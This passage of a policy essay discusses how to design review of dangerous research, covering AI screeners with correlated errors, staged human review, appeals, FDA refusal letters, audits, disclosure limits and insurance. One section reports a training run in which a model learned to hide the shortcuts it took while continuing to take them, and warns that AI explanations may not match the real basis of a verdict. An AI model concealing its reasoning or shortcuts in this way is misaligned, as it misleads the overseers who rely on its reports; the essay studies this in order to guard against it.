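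Adding more models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that their combined votes were only as informative as about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority verdicts were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than they would have been if the models had voted independently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

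Buying the second model from another company may not help much either. Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between models from different companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). By contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did models that were individually accurate. An operator that picks the two best models may therefore get two that make many of the same errors.

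A weaker model can be a better addition to a panel than a stronger one because it fails on different cases. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority verdict from 90.0% to 91.5%, although the three best models alone reached 93.3%. On a second set of questions, about the safety of answers, even the leading models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the mixed panel did best. Judging dangerous research may be more like the second set.

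People and software probably make different mistakes, but no one seems to have measured this for dangerous research. The operator would have to measure it with test cases.

### A staged design

A second screener is inexpensive enough to read every proposal, so it can find dangerous projects that the first one passed, unlike human reviewers who see only the proposals the first one flagged. Suppose two independent screeners each catch 95% of dangerous projects and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and applicants again submit 100,000 proposals, 100 of them dangerous.

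| Flagged by | Dangerous | Harmless | Chance of danger | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither screener** | 0.25 | 90,160 | 0.0003% | Approve within days |
| **One screener** | 9.5 | 9,490 | 0.1% | A person reviews it |
| **Both screeners** | 90 | 250 | 27% | Refuse, and invite a safer version |

Proposals flagged by only one screener fall exactly on the threshold, where a human verdict is most useful because it can change the decision either way. If both screeners flag a proposal, it would still have about a 0.4% chance of being dangerous even after two human approvals, so the applicant needs to change the project or supply new evidence.

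Refusing every project that a single screener flags has an expected loss of about 200,000 lives. If two screeners check each project and a person with 10% error rates reviews each disagreement, the expected loss falls to about 48,000. At two hours each, those reviews would occupy about 11 people. The lower loss assumes that the screeners' errors are independent, so that both miss about 0.25 dangerous projects on average. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, both would miss about three, and the expected loss would be about 130,000.

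Only research that could cause severe harm needs this treatment. If the worst outcome is an accident that the laboratory can clean up, the operator can use one screener with a higher threshold and send only the cases near that threshold to a person. Someone who knows the field should decide which class a proposal belongs to, because applicants will want the easier one, and putting a dangerous project there by mistake removes its second screener.

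These figures are based on a fixed set of proposals, but applicants would adapt to the screening, as they do in Carpenter and Ting's model. Adding a second screener might lead some laboratories to drop their riskiest ideas and others to work in places without screening.

### A named official and honest reasons

Each decision on a flagged project should carry the name of the official who made it. Otherwise the operator can blame the software, and the supplier can blame the operator's instructions. But naming an official is useful only if that person has the power and time to decide. The humanities grant cancellations went out under the name of a chairman who could not overrule the list. A single official with 9,500 borderline proposals a year would have to decide one about every 12 minutes and would soon be signing without reading, so the people who read the proposals should sign the decisions.

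The official should tell a refused applicant which part of the project is too dangerous, what the evidence is and what change would make the project acceptable. The applicant can then fix the plan or point out a mistake. This works only if the stated reason is the real one, but an AI model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its verdict.

Training can make such explanations less honest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, the model used 61% fewer words associated with shortcuts, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run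 where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty had taught it to stop mentioning them.

The run was not part of any production model, and its tasks were unrelated to screening research. Still, an operator could easily repeat the mistake. If an operator marks down any explanation that mentions the applicant's country, the country might stop affecting the screener's decisions, or it might still affect them while the screener writes about containment instead.

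The operator should therefore avoid training a screener on how acceptable its explanations look, and should test those explanations independently. If an explanation cites one step in the flu experiment as the problem, the operator can remove that step and resubmit the proposal. If the estimated danger hardly falls, the step was not the main reason for the refusal. This test is easier to run on software than on a person, who would remember the first version.

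### Appeals

A refused applicant should be able to appeal to people who had no part in the first decision. An appeal gives a second body the power to approve, so it reduces false rejections and adds some false approvals.

The error rates suggest that an appeal panel should have at least two members, all of whom must approve. When a reviewer refuses a borderline project, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 0.1% to about 0.9%. One approval from a new reviewer only brings that back to 0.1%, while two bring it down to about 0.01%. In the staged example, the first reviewers would refuse about 950 harmless borderline projects a year. If all the refused applicants appealed, a two-member panel would clear about 770 of those projects and let through a dangerous one about once in 12 years.

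A panel that shares the first reviewer's training, or relies on the same AI model, would do much worse because it would repeat many of the same mistakes. The operator can't detect this from the reversal rate alone, since a panel might almost never reverse a decision because it is timid or because the first reviewers are excellent. The operator can test the panel by sending it some cases that reviewers have deliberately decided wrongly.

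Appeals also favour applicants with lawyers and spare time, so the procedure should be short and free. Only refused applicants have a reason to appeal, which gradually pushes decisions toward approval. To balance this, an outvoted reviewer or the laboratory's biosafety officer should be able to appeal against an approval before the dangerous step begins.

### What the FDA learned from publishing its refusals

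When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. For a long time, the public learned about these refusals mostly from the companies. A 2015 FDA analysis found that companies' public statements had left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness, according to HMP Global Learning Network. When the agency had asked for a new trial, companies failed to say so 40% of the time.

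On July 10, 2025, the FDA published more than 200 of these letters and called it "radical transparency". The lawyers Wicks and Butler pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (2025) that most of the letters were already public and that all concerned applications that were later approved. Anyone who read only that batch might think that every refused application is eventually approved.

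In September the FDA released 89 more letters and promised to publish new ones promptly. The 89 letters were the first released on pending or withdrawn applications, according to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025). RAPS reported one attorney's concern that the agency might be breaking its own disclosure rules. The FDA suspended the practice in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company filed a petition. In July it posted 14 more letters, a few days after confirming the pause to Fierce Biotech.

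An operator that publishes refusals voluntarily can stop, so its founding rules should require publication, and applicants should agree to this when they apply. The letters give the agency's reasons for refusing a drug but don't show whether the refusal was right.

A research operator should also publish how many proposals in each subject it approved, refused and sent back, and how long applicants waited. The number sent back matters because officials can block a proposal without recording a refusal by calling it incomplete, as Kelsey repeatedly did with thalidomide. The operator should also report withdrawals, because a falling refusal rate could mean either that it has become more lenient or that discouraged applicants have given up.

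### Planted cases, audits and logs

To measure mistakes, the operator can plant invented proposals, both dangerous and harmless, among the real ones. The harmless ones are needed because a reviewer tested only on dangerous proposals could get a perfect score by refusing everything. With 100 of each kind a year, a reviewer who misses ten of the dangerous ones probably has a true miss rate between about 5% and 18%.

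The same planted proposals can be used to check whether reviewers make the same mistakes. If two reviewers screen the same 100 dangerous proposals and each misses ten, they would both miss about one of the same proposals if their errors were independent. If they both missed six of the same proposals, their errors would be about as correlated as those of the leading models in Hossain and colleagues' tests. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to check for correlated errors before relying on a panel's agreement.

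Planted test proposals stop working once reviewers can recognise them, for example because they come from laboratories that nobody has heard of. Real laboratories could agree to lend their names. People outside the operator should write the test proposals and keep the correct answers, so that the operator isn't assessing its own system.

Audits cover real decisions, but the 2026 US pathogen policy provides for audits only of projects that scientists have declared harmless, which pushes people toward flagging more. Evaluations of gatekeepers often have a similar bias toward caution. In *Catching bugs*, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) say they think the Federal Select Agent Program, which licenses American laboratories to work with listed pathogens and toxins, has done good. This is partly because it had suspended or revoked about ten licences by 2016, when roughly 300 organisations were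 registered, and had prevented about ten hazardous experiments by late 2021. These figures show that the programme stops risky work, but not whether any of those experiments would have been worth the risk. *Catching bugs* found only limited and mixed evidence on whether the rules have held back research on biological defence.

An operator should have auditors examine equal numbers of approvals and refusals, mostly from near the threshold, because a random sample of 500 unflagged approvals would contain a dangerous project only about once in 40 audits. The auditors should judge whether the evidence supported the estimated risk, not whether the project was dangerous. When *H* is huge, most sensible refusals are of harmless projects, so an auditor who counted those as mistakes would fault nearly every refusal.

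The operator should also log every change to the model, its instructions, the definition of danger and the threshold. Each entry should include who made the change, why, and how many of a fixed set of old proposals would now get a different verdict. The system should make the entries automatically and send a copy to an outside body at once, because the people who make the changes could otherwise omit entries or edit them unnoticed. The log won't record a supplier's unannounced changes, so the operator still has to keep retesting the model.

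### How much to reveal

Publishing the reasons for a refusal can reveal the danger itself. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe how, in 1940, physicists outside Germany withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Publishing the correct measurement might have helped them a great deal.

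If the operator refused the bird flu project because a particular mutation would probably work, publishing that reason would show a hostile reader which mutation to try first. The applicant and the appeal panel need the full reasons, but the public record can give a broad category, such as "could increase spread between mammals". For the rarest kinds of project, even a category might identify the laboratory, so the operator could publish combined figures for several years. Auditors with security clearance should still see everything, because secrecy would otherwise hide mistakes and favouritism too.

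Openness can also help applicants evade review. Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that laboratories can cover up faults just before a visit if they know the inspector's checklist. They suggest keeping the checklist private, updating it often and making unannounced inspections, though they call the evidence on such gaming very ambiguous. Unannounced visits seem the best of these for research, because they check what a laboratory is doing rather than how it described the work, and don't require the operator to hide its rules from honest applicants.

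### Legal limits in the United States

American law gives a gatekeeper more freedom to stop a hazardous experiment than to stop people from publishing about it. According to Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous AI, a system for classifying AI research as secret would be a "classic" prior restraint, meaning a government order that blocks speech in advance. Courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional, and the government can justify one only by showing that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A prediction that a paper might help an attacker in ten years would probably fail that test.

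Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme for releasing AI models would fare better in court. Courts would probably treat it as an "administrative" prior restraint, which they accept more readily if the procedure protects the applicant. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a court. A deadline and a real right of appeal may therefore help a gatekeeper survive a lawsuit.

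The flu experiment involves a physical virus, so a rule against making the virus mostly regulates conduct. AI research is harder to classify as conduct or speech because the experiment and the publication can be the same code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government said he needed an arms-export licence. A federal district court agreed with Bernstein that the rule restrained his speech. The dispute never reached the Supreme Court, and later courts have considered how much a given program expresses ideas and how much it performs a function. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights, the numbers that training produces.

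The government can avoid some of these problems by attaching conditions to its own funding, as the 2026 pathogen policy does, though the humanities ruling shows that it can't choose projects by viewpoint. A gate that also covered privately funded AI work would almost certainly need a new law. Mark and Scher point to the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, since it lets the government classify nuclear research even when private scientists do it. They also warn that the usual federal rulemaking process may be too slow for AI.

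### Liability and compulsory insurance

A government could let laboratories run projects without prior approval and make them pay for any harm. It could also require them to carry insurance, so that there is money to compensate anyone who is hurt. Riskier laboratories would pay higher premiums, and insurers would demand precautions such as better air filters or staff vaccination.

Insurers have an advantage over a public gatekeeper. An insurer loses the premium if it turns away a sound project and pays for the damage if it accepts a reckless one, whereas an official who refuses a sound project usually loses nothing. Insurers also compete, so an applicant who gets an unreasonable answer from one can try another.

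Insurance doesn't work for harm on the scale of a pandemic. Suppose a flu laboratory has a 0.01% chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 17 million people, the low end of the estimates by Lipsitch and Inglesby. At $10 million per life, the damage would be $170 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Covering the expected harm would take a premium of $17 billion a year, which amounts to a ban. If the law capped the payout at $1 billion, the expected claims would be only $100,000 a year. The laboratory could afford that, but the premium would cover less than a hundred-thousandth of the expected harm. The United States requires nuclear power plants to carry insurance and caps what the industry must pay for an accident, but it still requires a licence to run one.

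Liability also depends on proving who caused the harm, and investigators may never establish where an epidemic began. If an attacker used a published method years later, a court might not hold the scientists responsible. Insurers could not set accurate premiums without a record of past losses.

Liability can also cause false rejections. The maker of LYMErix, a vaccine against Lyme disease, withdrew it from the American market in 2002 amid lawsuits and poor sales, although the FDA had not found it unsafe. In 1986, after lawsuits drove several manufacturers of childhood vaccines out of the business, Congress had created a public compensation scheme for injuries from those vaccines.

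Compulsory insurance could replace prior approval for research whose worst outcome is an infected technician or a contaminated building. Such harm is small enough to pay for, usually traceable, and common enough for insurers to estimate the risk. Reviewers would then have more time for the few projects that could start an epidemic, which would still need prior approval because no payment could make up for the harm.
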